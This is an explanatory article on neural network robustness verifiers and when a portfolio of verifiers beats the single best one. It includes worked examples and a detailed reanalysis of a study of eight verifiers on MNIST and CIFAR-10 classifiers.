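# Why neural network robustness verifiers differ from instance to instance, and when a portfolio beats the best single verifier

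## What robustness verifiers do and how a set of them is measured

A neural network robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input alters a network's answer. The network is usually an image classifier, which takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Changes too slight for a person to notice can flip that answer, and attack programs search for such changes. An attack that fails doesn't prove that no such change exists, since a different attack might have succeeded. A verifier has to cover every change up to a chosen size.

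Researchers have built many verifiers using different mathematics, and they do not all solve the same problems. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight of them in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* and found that none was best throughout. Yet *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's latest annual competition, as it had the year before. Anyone checking a network can run the top tool or several tools, and the better choice depends on how much the other tools add and how much computation they need.

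### The question and its possible answers

Let x₀ be an input that the network correctly assigns to class c, and write f_k(x) for the network's score for class k on input x. The margin at x is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival:

m(x) = f_c(x) − (the largest f_k(x) among the other classes k ≠ c)

The network is locally robust at x₀ within the perturbation radius ε if m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any one input value. For an image, all pixels may change at once, each independently by up to ε. If pixel values are limited to 256 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each pixel move by one step. Because the property is local, a proof for one image does not carry over to another.

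*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) recasts this yes-or-no question as a minimisation problem, in which the verifier looks for the lowest margin anywhere in the permitted box. If that margin is positive, the property holds by that amount. If it is negative, the input where it occurs is a counterexample.

An instance is a single verification question, defined by a network, an input, a radius and a time limit. The time limit is included because a verifier that fails in five minutes may succeed in an hour. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier paired with each of a hundred images.

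A verifier can answer "sat" (satisfiable) or "unsat" (unsatisfiable). The competition's file format describes a counterexample, so "sat" means that the verifier found one, and "unsat" means that none exists and the network is robust on that instance. If the verifier runs out of time or memory before reaching either answer, the instance stays unsolved, which is no evidence for or against the network's robustness.

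A verifier is sound if it returns unsat only when the property holds. It is complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it would settle every instance it supports. Incomplete methods typically compute only a guaranteed lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. Most comparisons between verifiers concern complete ones, which still differ in practice because each leaves some instances unsolved under a real time limit.

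Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU units is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponentially growing running time in the worst case. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), so it leaves a positive number unchanged (the active state) and replaces a negative one with zero (the inactive state). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, whose minimum over a box is easy to find. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the paper had 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

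They still proved properties of those networks, because a search can ignore most of the combinations. If the box of permitted inputs is small, many ReLUs have inputs that stay positive or stay negative throughout it, and these ReLUs need no case distinction. The unstable ones, whose input can take either sign, make an instance hard. Difficulty therefore depends on the radius of the box as well as the size of the network, as Bunel and colleagues point out. A verifier's running time depends on how well it avoids examining cases, and verifiers do this in different ways.

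### The main families

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. For verification, the constraints describe a counterexample: an input inside the box, the network's arithmetic, and a margin of zero or less. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. It first uses the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to look for values that satisfy the linear part. Then it picks a ReLU whose two variables do not match and repairs it, which may break another constraint. Occasionally it has to split, trying the active state first and backtracking if that leads to a contradiction. It therefore spends its time on long runs of simplex steps and repairs, which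 splitting multiplies. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a newer tool, NeuralSAT, among the entrants. NeuralSAT adds clause learning from SAT solving, which means that after a contradiction it records the combination of choices that caused it, so that the search does not try that combination again.

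Mixed-integer programming (MIP) hands the minimisation to a general-purpose optimiser. Suppose a ReLU has input z, known to lie between l and u, and output y. The encoding that Bunel and colleagues set out introduces a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, these constraints force y = 0, and when δ = 1, they force y = z, so the encoding is exact. An optimiser solves it by letting some of the δ take fractional values, solving the resulting linear program, and fixing the δ one after another in a search tree. Nearly all the time goes into solving these linear programs. Loose limits l and u make the linear programs weaker approximations, which makes the tree larger. Whether computing tighter limits beforehand saves time overall depends on the instance.

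Bound propagation is a fast but incomplete method that computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's values layer by layer. CROWN, a widely used version, uses linear functions as bounds instead of plain numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, it puts one straight line above the ReLU, u(z − l)/(u − l), and one below it, αz, where any α from 0 to 1 is valid. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers gives a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the input, whose minimum is easy to compute. α-CROWN refines this by tuning the slopes α with gradient ascent to raise the bound.

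Branch and bound makes an incomplete verifier complete. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the instance into the case where its input is positive and the case where it is negative, and bounds each. It closes any case with a positive bound and splits the rest again. Most of its time goes into computing large numbers of bounds that are each quick to compute, many of them in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Until 2021, verifiers had to choose between linear programming, which took full account of the splits already made but was slow, and bound propagation, which was fast but could not use them. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed much of this trade-off by attaching a multiplier β to each split and optimising it along with α. It reports speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with linear programming.

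The remaining family of verifiers passes whole sets of values through the network. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1, so its shape is always symmetric. A star set allows any linear constraints on the coefficients, so it can fit the true set of values more closely. König (2025) explains in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that optimising over a zonotope is efficient, while optimising over a star set requires solving a linear program. An exact star-set method splits its set in two at each unstable ReLU, and it slows down as the number of sets grows. Among the competition tools, nnenum and NNV use star sets, and CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes.

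These families overlap. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and other earlier methods are special cases of branch and bound that differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and in which order. Many tools also run a quick attack, since any counterexample disproves robustness, however it is found. One tool can also combine methods from several families, which has led to confusion over names. β-CROWN is an algorithm that incorporates splits into the bounds, while α,β-CROWN is the tool entered in competitions. Ladner and colleagues list β-CROWN as one component of the tool, along with α-CROWN, methods that tighten the bounds with extra constraints, and a MIP formulation for smaller networks. The literature does not use the two names consistently. König's thesis lists as αβ-CROWN a verifier that the 2024 study by König and colleagues calls β-CROWN.

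### One margin, several bounds

A network small enough to work by hand shows how methods part ways. It has one input x, two ReLUs, and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

on the interval from −1 to 1, that is, with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1. Up to x = −0.5 both ReLUs give zero and the margin is 0.1. It then climbs, and from x = 0 onwards it stays at 0.6. The true minimum is 0.1, and the right answer is unsat.

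Interval bounds treat each ReLU separately. ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5, and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on the margin is 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. No input reaches this bound, because x would have to be both at most −0.5 and equal to 1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it does not track that both ReLUs have the same input.

Linear bounds do keep one. The margin subtracts ReLU(x), so the bound needs the line above it, (x + 1)/2. For ReLU(x + 0.5) it needs a line below, α(x + 0.5). Together they give

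m(x) ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.4

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.9 with α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and −0.4 with α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.5, where x drops out and the bound is −0.15. A linear program that uses both lower limits on the first ReLU at once (its output is at least 0 and at least x + 0.5) also gives −0.15, so the extra computation does not improve the bound here.

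Splitting at x = 0 completes the proof that the margin is positive. For x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and the margin is exactly (x + 0.5) − x + 0.1 = 0.6. For x ≤ 0, the second ReLU gives zero and the first gives at least zero, so the margin is at least 0.1.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.9 | none |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.4 | none |
| Linear bounds, best α | −0.15 | none |
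| Linear program | −0.15 | none |
| Split at x = 0, then linear bounds | 0.6 and 0.1 | unsat |
| MIP, solved to the end | 0.1 | unsat |

The choice of split also matters. If the verifier splits the other ReLU, at x = −0.5, but keeps the old line above ReLU(x), the bound is still −0.15 on both sides. If it recomputes that line for each side, both bounds are 0.1. A verifier that uses plain interval bounds can also finish, but its bound on the half from 0 to 1 is −0.4, so it must split that half again at 0.5 and handle three cases instead of the two that linear bounds needed. Each interval case takes less computation, so which method is faster depends on the machine and the network.

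If we replace the constant 0.1 with a number a, the interval bound becomes a − 1, the best linear bound a − 0.25 and the true minimum a. When a is above 1, interval bounds are enough to verify the instance, and a more sophisticated method wastes time. Between 0.25 and 1, linear bounds suffice without a split. Between 0 and 0.25, the verifier has to split. When a is negative, the fastest way to settle the instance is an attack that finds a counterexample. The network's structure is the same in all four cases. On a real network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, changing the image or the radius can similarly move an instance from one case to another.

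### Running more than one verifier

Comparisons between one verifier and several use two reference points. The single best verifier is the one with the best total result on a benchmark. The virtual best verifier is a hypothetical verifier that uses whichever real verifier does best on each instance, with no overhead. A portfolio that only runs these verifiers can't solve more instances than the virtual best verifier does, so if the virtual best is barely better than the single best, a portfolio can improve results only a little.

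Portfolios come in a few forms. A parallel portfolio starts several verifiers at once on an instance and stops at the first answer. A sequential schedule runs them in turn on the same processor, each for a set number of seconds. Per-instance selection runs only one verifier, which a statistical model trained on past runs predicts will do best. The model bases its prediction on features of the instance, such as the number of unstable ReLUs or the margin at the unperturbed input. Selection uses the least computing time, but the features take time to compute and the model can choose the wrong verifier. A parallel portfolio avoids that risk by running all its verifiers, which takes more computing time.

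König and colleagues require that all the verifiers in a portfolio together use no more computing than the single verifier they are compared with. If the single verifier gets T processor-seconds, each of the k verifiers in an evenly split portfolio gets T/k. With a budget of one hour, four verifiers get 15 minutes each. The portfolio then solves an instance only if some member finishes within 15 minutes, and it may miss an instance that the single best verifier would have solved in 20. Without this rule, a parallel portfolio of sound verifiers could never solve fewer instances than its best member, which would make the comparison worthless. The rule is harder to apply when one verifier needs a GPU and another a single processor core, because a second on one is not equivalent to a second on the other.

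These ideas are much older than neural network verification. In 1976, John Rice described algorithm selection as a problem in its own right. The task is to map a problem's measurable features to the algorithm that will perform best on it. In 1997, Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg borrowed the idea of a portfolio from finance. When running times are unpredictable, dividing computing time among several algorithms can lower both the expected time and the risk of a very long run. In 2001, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman studied when a portfolio helps with randomised search, where the same program can take seconds on one run and hours on the next.

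The best-known success is SATzilla, a system for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. It chose among existing solvers for each formula. Pellegrino, Akgün and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer-Based Feature Learning for Algorithm Selection in Combinatorial Optimisation*, describe how it moved from predicting each solver's performance to predicting which solver in each pair would do better. They attribute much of its success to features that experts designed for SAT. In constraint programming, CPHydra and SUNNY look up similar past instances and build a schedule of solvers to run one after another on each new instance.

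Such combinations are now routine in software verification, which aims to prove properties of ordinary programs. About a third of the entries at SV-COMP 2025, the field's main competition, used algorithm selection or a portfolio, according to *A Portfolio-Based Solver for Constrained Horn Clauses* (Dobos-Kovács, Bajczi and Vörös, 2025). Many of these tools choose among their own algorithms, while others run several outside tools. To deal with the second kind, the competition's rules define a "meta verifier" as a combination of existing components whose every result some component could have produced alone (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Meta verifiers run in the competition but get no official rank. The competition also comes close to applying the equal-budget rule, because each run gets 15 minutes of processor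 time in total across four processing units, so a tool that keeps four components running in parallel has under four minutes for each.

### Crediting the members of a set

The simplest score is the number of instances solved, but it ignores speed. PAR-2 averages the running time over all instances and counts each unsolved instance as twice the time limit, so lower is better. The factor of two is a convention, and it can decide a ranking. Suppose the limit is 100 seconds and there are two instances. Verifier A solves each in 90 seconds, while verifier B solves one in 1 second and times out on the other. Their PAR-2 scores are 90 and 100.5, so A ranks higher. König and colleagues report average running times that count a timeout as the limit itself. On that measure the scores are 90 and 50.5, so B ranks higher.

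Neither a count nor a PAR-2 score says whether two verifiers solve the same instances. For that, König and colleagues use two measures. Let V be the set of all verifiers under comparison and s(V) the number of instances that at least one of them solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is the number of solved instances lost when v leaves:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v)

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, instead imagines building up the set one verifier at a time. It credits v with whatever v adds on joining, and takes the average over all n! orders in which the n verifiers could join:

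φ(v) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [s(those before v, plus v) − s(those before v)]

Take nine instances and three verifiers. A and B both solve instances 1 to 7, and C solves 6 to 9. All three together solve nine. Without A they still solve nine, because B covers for it, and the same goes for B. Without C they solve seven. The marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 2. For the Shapley values there are six orders to go through:

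| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 19/6 | 19/6 | 16/6 |

The averages add up to 54/6 = 9, the number of instances solved. When the score is a count of solved instances, a quicker way to get the same averages is to split one point per solved instance equally among the verifiers that solve it. A gets half a point for each of instances 1 to 5 and a third of a point for each of 6 and 7, which is again 19/6.

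Marginal contribution can understate the value of verifiers that solve the same instances. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, yet dropping both would lose five instances. The measure also depends on which other verifiers are in the set. If an exact copy of C were added, C's marginal contribution would fall from 2 to 0. A low value therefore means only that other verifiers in this set can replace the verifier.

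The Shapley value does not have that problem, but it is not a reliable way to choose a smaller set. A and B have the two highest values here, yet together they solve only seven instances, while A with C, or B with C, solves all nine. The Shapley value divides credit for what the whole set achieved, so choosing a smaller set requires comparing s for the candidate sets themselves.

In this form, both measures count an instance solved in one second the same as one solved just before the limit. They also assume that every verifier gets the full time limit. In the example, the single best verifier, A, solves seven instances and the virtual best solves nine, so a portfolio of A and C seems to gain two. But suppose A and C each get half the time limit. If A needs more than half the limit on instances 1, 2 and 3, and all the other successful runs finish within half the limit, the portfolio solves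 only the six instances from 4 to 9, one fewer than A solves alone with the full limit.

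## Eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers

Researchers who introduce a new verifier usually test it on a handful of networks, often ones they prepared for the purpose, and seldom explain how they chose the verifiers they compared it with. Several groups can therefore each claim to have the best verifier without having run their tools on the same instances. König and colleagues ran eight complete verifiers on one large collection of networks that others had already published.

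### The networks, the verifiers and their settings

Of the 79 image classifiers, 41 classify MNIST images (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and 38 classify CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes). König and colleagues drew 100 images for each network and asked whether the network's answer for each image was robust at nine radii between 0.004 and 0.04, giving 7,900 instances per radius and 71,100 in all. The runs took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. Most of the detailed results are for a radius of 0.012, which lets each pixel value change by about 3/255.

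The 79 networks are somewhat less varied than one might expect from their number. The paper lists 60 of them as coming from the repository of ERAN, a verification toolkit. Of those 60, 18 share one design, with six layers of 500 units, and differ only in dataset, training method and activation function. One of the eight verifiers, MN-BaB, builds on ERAN.

| Verifier | Year | Runs on | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
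| BaBSB | 2018 | CPU | branch and bound, with quick trial bounds to choose each split |
| Neurify | 2018 | CPU | symbolic intervals, refined where they are too loose |
| Marabou | 2019 | CPU | SMT solving based on the simplex algorithm |
| nnenum | 2020 | CPU | star sets |
| VeriNet | 2020 | CPU | symbolic intervals and a gradient-based attack |
| BaDNB | 2021 | GPU | branch and bound on a reformulated MIP |
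| β-CROWN | 2021 | GPU | bound propagation that takes account of splits |
| MN-BaB | 2022 | GPU | bound propagation with constraints on several ReLUs jointly |

Symbolic intervals are a form of bound propagation that keeps each unit's limits as expressions in the network's inputs. The study included only complete verifiers that either finished in the competition's top five in 2021 or 2022 or work through DNNV, an interface that translates a network and a property into each verifier's input format. König and colleagues dropped tools such as Reluplex that had a successor. They also dropped MIPVerify because DNNV could not pass robustness queries to it, so no verifier in the study simply passes the whole instance to a MIP optimiser.

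The verifiers in this table are now old. Of the 13 entrants that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, only α,β-CROWN, which came first, and nnenum, which came eleventh, are in this table or descend from a verifier in it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests newer verifiers on specially constructed instances.

Each verifier had 3,600 seconds per instance. The CPU verifiers ran through DNNV on one processor core with 3 GB of memory. The GPU verifiers ran as standalone programs on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, with no memory limit beyond the card's own. DNNV's copy of VeriNet was older than the standalone version, so VeriNet may have solved fewer instances than the newer version would have.

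König and colleagues ran every verifier with its default settings, because ordinary users run a tool as downloaded and have to accept its limits. In the annual competition, by contrast, developers see the benchmarks beforehand and adapt their tools to them. Such tuning is hard for an outsider, because most verifiers have dozens of settings and some also call an optimiser with many settings of its own.

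That is a good argument from the user's point of view, but using default settings changes what the results measure. If VeriNet solves an instance that nnenum leaves unsolved, nnenum might have solved it with other settings. A user may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of combining default tools by tuning just one of them. König and colleagues accept that tuning might improve a verifier's results, and they treat evaluations with default and tuned settings as complementary. In their reanalysis of the 2022 competition, whose entrants had tuned their tools, β-CROWN led the GPU verifiers in every category.

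### Results at a radius of 0.012

On each dataset, 25 of the networks use ReLUs and no max pooling, and all eight verifiers accept such networks in principle. These networks give 2,500 instances per dataset. The marginal contributions and Shapley values below are counts of instances, and König and colleagues computed them separately for the five CPU verifiers and the three GPU verifiers.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | CIFAR solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
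|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| *Any CPU verifier* | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
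| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| *Any GPU verifier* | 2,308 | | | 2,364 | | |

The ranking of the verifiers changes with the dataset. On CPU, nnenum nearly ties with VeriNet for first place on MNIST but comes last on CIFAR, where Neurify leads. On GPU, β-CROWN leads on MNIST with 2,247. BaDNB is far behind on MNIST but leads on CIFAR with 2,332.

Of the instances that the CPU verifiers settled, 1,744 of 1,913 were unsat on MNIST, while 946 of 972 were sat on CIFAR. At a radius of 0.012, the study therefore mostly tests proving robustness on MNIST and finding counterexamples on CIFAR. Differences in training probably help explain this split. Several of the MNIST networks were trained to resist changes of 0.1 or 0.3, many times larger than the radius tested, while the corresponding CIFAR networks were trained against changes of at most 8/255 (0.031).

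Only 42 MNIST instances, and no CIFAR instances, were solved by all five CPU verifiers. König and colleagues take the lack of overlap on CIFAR as a sign of structural differences between instances. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because one poor performer can keep the common set small, and nnenum solved only 76 CIFAR instances.

β-CROWN's row for MNIST looks contradictory at first. It solved the most instances and has the highest Shapley value, yet its marginal contribution is zero. The published counts are enough to work out the whole overlap. All three GPU verifiers solved 948 instances. β-CROWN shared another 1,102 with MN-BaB alone and 197 with BaDNB alone, and it solved none that both of the others missed. BaDNB and MN-BaB shared 35 that β-CROWN missed, MN-BaB alone solved 18 and BaDNB alone solved 8. Someone who owned the other two tools could delete β-CROWN and lose nothing, provided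 that each of them still had its full hour.

There are far fewer verifiers to choose from for networks without plain ReLUs. Some of these networks use tanh or sigmoid units, which apply smooth S-shaped functions, and others use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of each small group of values. On CPU, only VeriNet solved any tanh or sigmoid instances. It solved 556 of 600 tanh instances and 581 of 600 sigmoid instances on MNIST, but none on CIFAR. On GPU, β-CROWN solved only 319 and 306 of the same MNIST instances, although VeriNet is the older tool. MN-BaB returned an error on every tanh instance. With max pooling, the best result on MNIST was β-CROWN's 128 out of 400.

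### The room above the single best verifier

A portfolio can improve on the single best verifier only up to the virtual best, which here solves every instance that at least one verifier solved.

| Verifiers and dataset | Single best verifier | Solved by any | Room | Room as a share of the single best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 | 1,913 | 114 | 6.3% |
| CPU, CIFAR | Neurify, 915 | 972 | 57 | 6.2% |
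| GPU, MNIST | β-CROWN, 2,247 | 2,308 | 61 | 2.7% |
| GPU, CIFAR | BaDNB, 2,332 | 2,364 | 32 | 1.4% |

In slides for NeurIPS 2024, König and colleagues said the study showed "major potential" for parallel portfolios and algorithm selection. On these counts the potential is modest, particularly on GPU. It looks larger if the alternative is to use one verifier for both datasets. β-CROWN, the best single choice on GPU, solved 4,075 of 5,000 instances, while the three GPU verifiers together solved 4,672, a difference of 597. But running β-CROWN on MNIST and BaDNB on CIFAR solves 4,579, so a more sophisticated way of combining the three could solve at most 93 more.

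Besides solving more instances, a portfolio could save time on instances that every member solves. When König and colleagues compared running times on CIFAR, BaDNB and β-CROWN were each faster on some instances, sometimes by a wide margin. MN-BaB was often the fastest of the three, although it solved the fewest instances. The study gives no running time for the virtual best verifier, so the size of the possible saving is unknown.

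König and colleagues tested two portfolios at the same CPU budget as a single verifier, giving each of two verifiers 1,800 seconds instead of giving one 3,600. On MNIST, VeriNet with nnenum solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR, Neurify with VeriNet solved 963, 48 more than Neurify alone. The CIFAR pair therefore solved 48 of the 57 possible additional instances, while the MNIST pair solved only 18 of 114.

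Halving the time limit isn't the main reason for the poor result on MNIST, because successes mostly come early and the second half hour adds few. The reported average times count a failure as 3,600 seconds, so subtracting the failures gives the average time of a success. That is about 52 seconds for VeriNet on MNIST and about 25 for Neurify on CIFAR. On CIFAR, the marginal contributions limit the loss to at most one instance. nnenum solved 8 instances that no other verifier solved, so Neurify and VeriNet could have solved at most 964 with a full hour each, and they solved 963 with half an hour each.

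The MNIST pair, VeriNet and nnenum, did poorly because much of the possible improvement was on instances that only the omitted verifiers solved. BaBSB, Marabou and Neurify each solved some instances that no other CPU verifier did, 69 in total, so the pair could have solved at most 1,844. König and colleagues had picked the two verifiers with the highest Shapley values, but those two solve largely the same instances. Neurify might have been a better partner for VeriNet. With a full hour, it would have added at least 26 instances, although it solved only half as many as nnenum overall. The study did not include a run of that pair, so its performance with 1,800 seconds per verifier is unknown.

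### Why relative contributions look large

Much of the paper's case for complementarity rests on relative marginal contributions. A verifier's relative marginal contribution is its marginal contribution divided by the sum of everyone's:

RMC(v) = MC(v) / (the sum of MC(u) over all verifiers u in the set)

On MNIST, Neurify has the highest value among the five CPU verifiers, 0.25, and König and colleagues conclude that it could verify "a sizable fraction of instances" on which the others failed. But 0.25 is Neurify's share of the five verifiers' total marginal contribution, 26 instances out of 103, and 26 is only about 1% of the 2,500 instances.

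The measure shows how complementarity is divided among the verifiers, but not how much of it there is. When the verifiers solve almost the same instances, the sum in the denominator is tiny, and some verifier still gets a large share of it. MN-BaB's 0.69 among the GPU verifiers on MNIST corresponds to 18 instances. For sigmoid networks on MNIST, β-CROWN's 0.66 and MN-BaB's 0.33 correspond to two instances and one. BaDNB's 0.90 on CIFAR corresponds to 250 instances, so the portfolio does depend on that tool. The absolute values, which are in an appendix, are a better guide to how many instances would go unsolved if a verifier were removed.

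A large marginal contribution doesn't mean a portfolio would help. BaDNB contributes those 250 instances because it performs so much better than the other two verifiers on CIFAR. Someone who runs BaDNB already solves those instances, and would gain at most 32 more by adding the other two.

### What changes with the radius

Over all nine radii, a portfolio has somewhat more room to improve on the best single verifier. The combined totals are sums of the Shapley values in the appendix, which add up to the number of instances solved by at least one verifier. On MNIST, the five CPU verifiers together solved about 17,320 of 22,500 instances and VeriNet alone solved 15,800, so a portfolio could solve up to 9.6% more than VeriNet, instead of 6.3%. On CIFAR, the possible gain for CPU verifiers rises from 6.2% to 8.0%. For the GPU verifiers, it rises from 2.7% to 4.2% on MNIST and stays at 1.4% on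 CIFAR.

Much of the increase on MNIST comes from Marabou. At a radius of 0.012, Marabou solved 20 instances that no other CPU verifier solved. Over all nine radii the total was 784, an average of about 95 at each of the other eight. The plots show Marabou's relative marginal contribution rising steeply as the radius grows, while those of the other verifiers decline. Most of the other verifiers solved far more instances than Marabou at small radii, but at the largest it kept up with them or did better. A user who chose a CPU verifier from results at a radius of 0.004 might therefore choose badly for 0.04.

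König and colleagues do not test why this happens. A wider box makes more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the bounds that methods like symbolic intervals depend on. This may hurt those methods more than Marabou, which searches with the simplex algorithm. Of Marabou's 9,457 answers on MNIST, 9,290 were unsat, which rules out the simple explanation that counterexamples become common at large radii and Marabou is good at finding them.

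The GPU results were similar. BaDNB's marginal contribution on MNIST was 8 at a radius of 0.012 and 287 over all nine radii, although it solved only about half as many instances as β-CROWN. β-CROWN's marginal contribution over the nine radii was 6, out of 18,955 instances solved. The Shapley values hardly changed, with β-CROWN and MN-BaB each near 40% of the total at every radius, because that measure depends mostly on the many instances that several verifiers solve. Shapley values alone therefore don't show the radius at which a second verifier becomes useful.

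On CIFAR, the radius made little difference to which verifiers contributed, whether they ran on CPU or GPU. König and colleagues also ran VeriNet and nnenum on MNIST at a radius of 0.2, five times the largest value in the main study, and each still solved some instances that the other did not.

### Counting only proofs of robustness

Several of the verifiers run an attack first, mainly to stop early. A verifier can then solve many instances because its attack is good, however weak or strong its proving method is. König and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting only unsat answers as solved. They add that measures such as adversarial accuracy, the share of images on which a network is both correct and robust, depend on unsat answers.

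On CIFAR, nnenum moves from last to first among the five CPU verifiers when only unsat results, which are proofs of robustness, are counted. It solved 76 instances, compared with 915 for Neurify and 841 for VeriNet, but 26 of its results were unsat, compared with 20 for each of the other two. No other CPU verifier proved robustness on an instance that nnenum missed, so nnenum alone would have been enough for someone who wanted robustness proofs for these networks on a CPU. On MNIST, counting only unsat results also puts nnenum ahead of VeriNet, by 1,686 to 1,675, and reduces the number of instances a portfolio could add to the single best verifier's total from 114 to 58.

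On GPU, by contrast, the relative gain from a portfolio is larger when only robustness proofs count. The three verifiers together proved 102 CIFAR instances robust, of which BaDNB proved 86 and β-CROWN 61. A perfect portfolio could therefore prove 16 more than BaDNB alone, a gain of 19%, compared with 1.4% when counterexamples count too. The 19% rests on very few instances, however. The figure of 86 also comes from a comparison of all eight verifiers that may have used a shorter GPU time limit, so the real gap could be smaller. MN-BaB solved 1,639 CIFAR instances overall but proved only 16 robust, all of which BaDNB or β-CROWN also proved.

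Over all nine radii on MNIST, VeriNet's relative marginal contribution among the eight verifiers falls from 0.24 to zero when counterexamples are not counted, while Marabou's rises from 0.44 to 0.61. VeriNet's contribution therefore came from its attack. A standalone attack program could easily replace a portfolio member like this.

The MNIST counts in these tables are inconsistent. BaBSB solved 358 instances, of which 161 were unsat, so 197 should be sat. Yet the paper counts only 169 sat instances for all five CPU verifiers together. König mentions in the thesis version that verifiers sometimes disagree about the same instance, and that answers without a counterexample counted as unsat. Such disagreements could explain the mismatch. If so, BaBSB's answers on some of the 23 instances that only it solved may be unreliable, because no second verifier confirmed them.

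### Unsupported networks and slow verifiers

A verifier can leave an instance unsolved because its method is too slow or its software can't process the network. For the ReLU networks, König and colleagues sorted the failures into timeouts, memory failures and miscellaneous errors. The last group contains error messages about the network's structure and many errors with no stated cause.

On CIFAR, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each had 1,400 miscellaneous errors, and BaBSB had 1,472. Each network comes with 100 images, so the first four tools may all have failed on the same 14 networks. Identical counts from four unrelated programs suggest a common cause, perhaps in the translation through DNNV. König and colleagues think that standalone versions might avoid some of these errors. The networks can be verified, since the GPU verifiers settled 2,364 of the 2,500 instances.

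If the software could not handle 1,400 of the instances, the CPU verifiers could attempt only 1,100. Neurify's 915 would then be 83% of the instances it could attempt, rather than the headline 37%. All five CPU verifiers together reached 88%.

On MNIST, Neurify ended in miscellaneous errors on all 1,000 instances from ten networks. It accepts an image only as an array with two or four dimensions, and most of these networks took three-dimensional arrays. Adding a dimension of size one for colour turns a 28 by 28 greyscale image into a three-dimensional array, and adding another for its position in a batch makes the array four-dimensional, without changing the pixels. Neurify solved 871 of the remaining 1,500 instances, often faster than any other tool.

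More memory did not fix most of nnenum's failures on MNIST. With a 3 GB limit, it ran out of memory on all 746 instances that it failed to solve. When König and colleagues raised the limit to 30 GB, it solved somewhat more, but 667 instances timed out.

VeriNet's 701 failures on MNIST were 697 timeouts and 4 memory failures, so the 114 of those instances that other CPU verifiers solved reflect a real difference in performance, at least with default settings. The 57 on CIFAR do too, provided that the same 14 networks were blocked for every tool.

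In the two GPU comparisons, however, hardly any of a portfolio's possible gain over the best single verifier is evidence that different algorithms suit different instances. On MNIST, 251 of the 253 instances that β-CROWN did not solve ended in miscellaneous errors. So β-CROWN failed with an error on at least 59 of the 61 instances that only other tools solved. On CIFAR, BaDNB's failures are also recorded only as errors, with no timeouts or memory failures. The CIFAR error counts are only approximate, since they exceed the number of unsolved instances by about 100 for each GPU verifier.

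A verifier can fail on an instance because it doesn't support one of the network's layers or its input format, or because it times out on a hard image. Both failures count as unsolved, and a second tool helps with both, but they call for different remedies. A trial on one or two images usually reveals a lack of support for the whole batch, so there is no need to split the time budget on every instance or train a model to select verifiers. Timeouts are much harder to predict, so a parallel portfolio or per-instance selection could be worthwhile for them.

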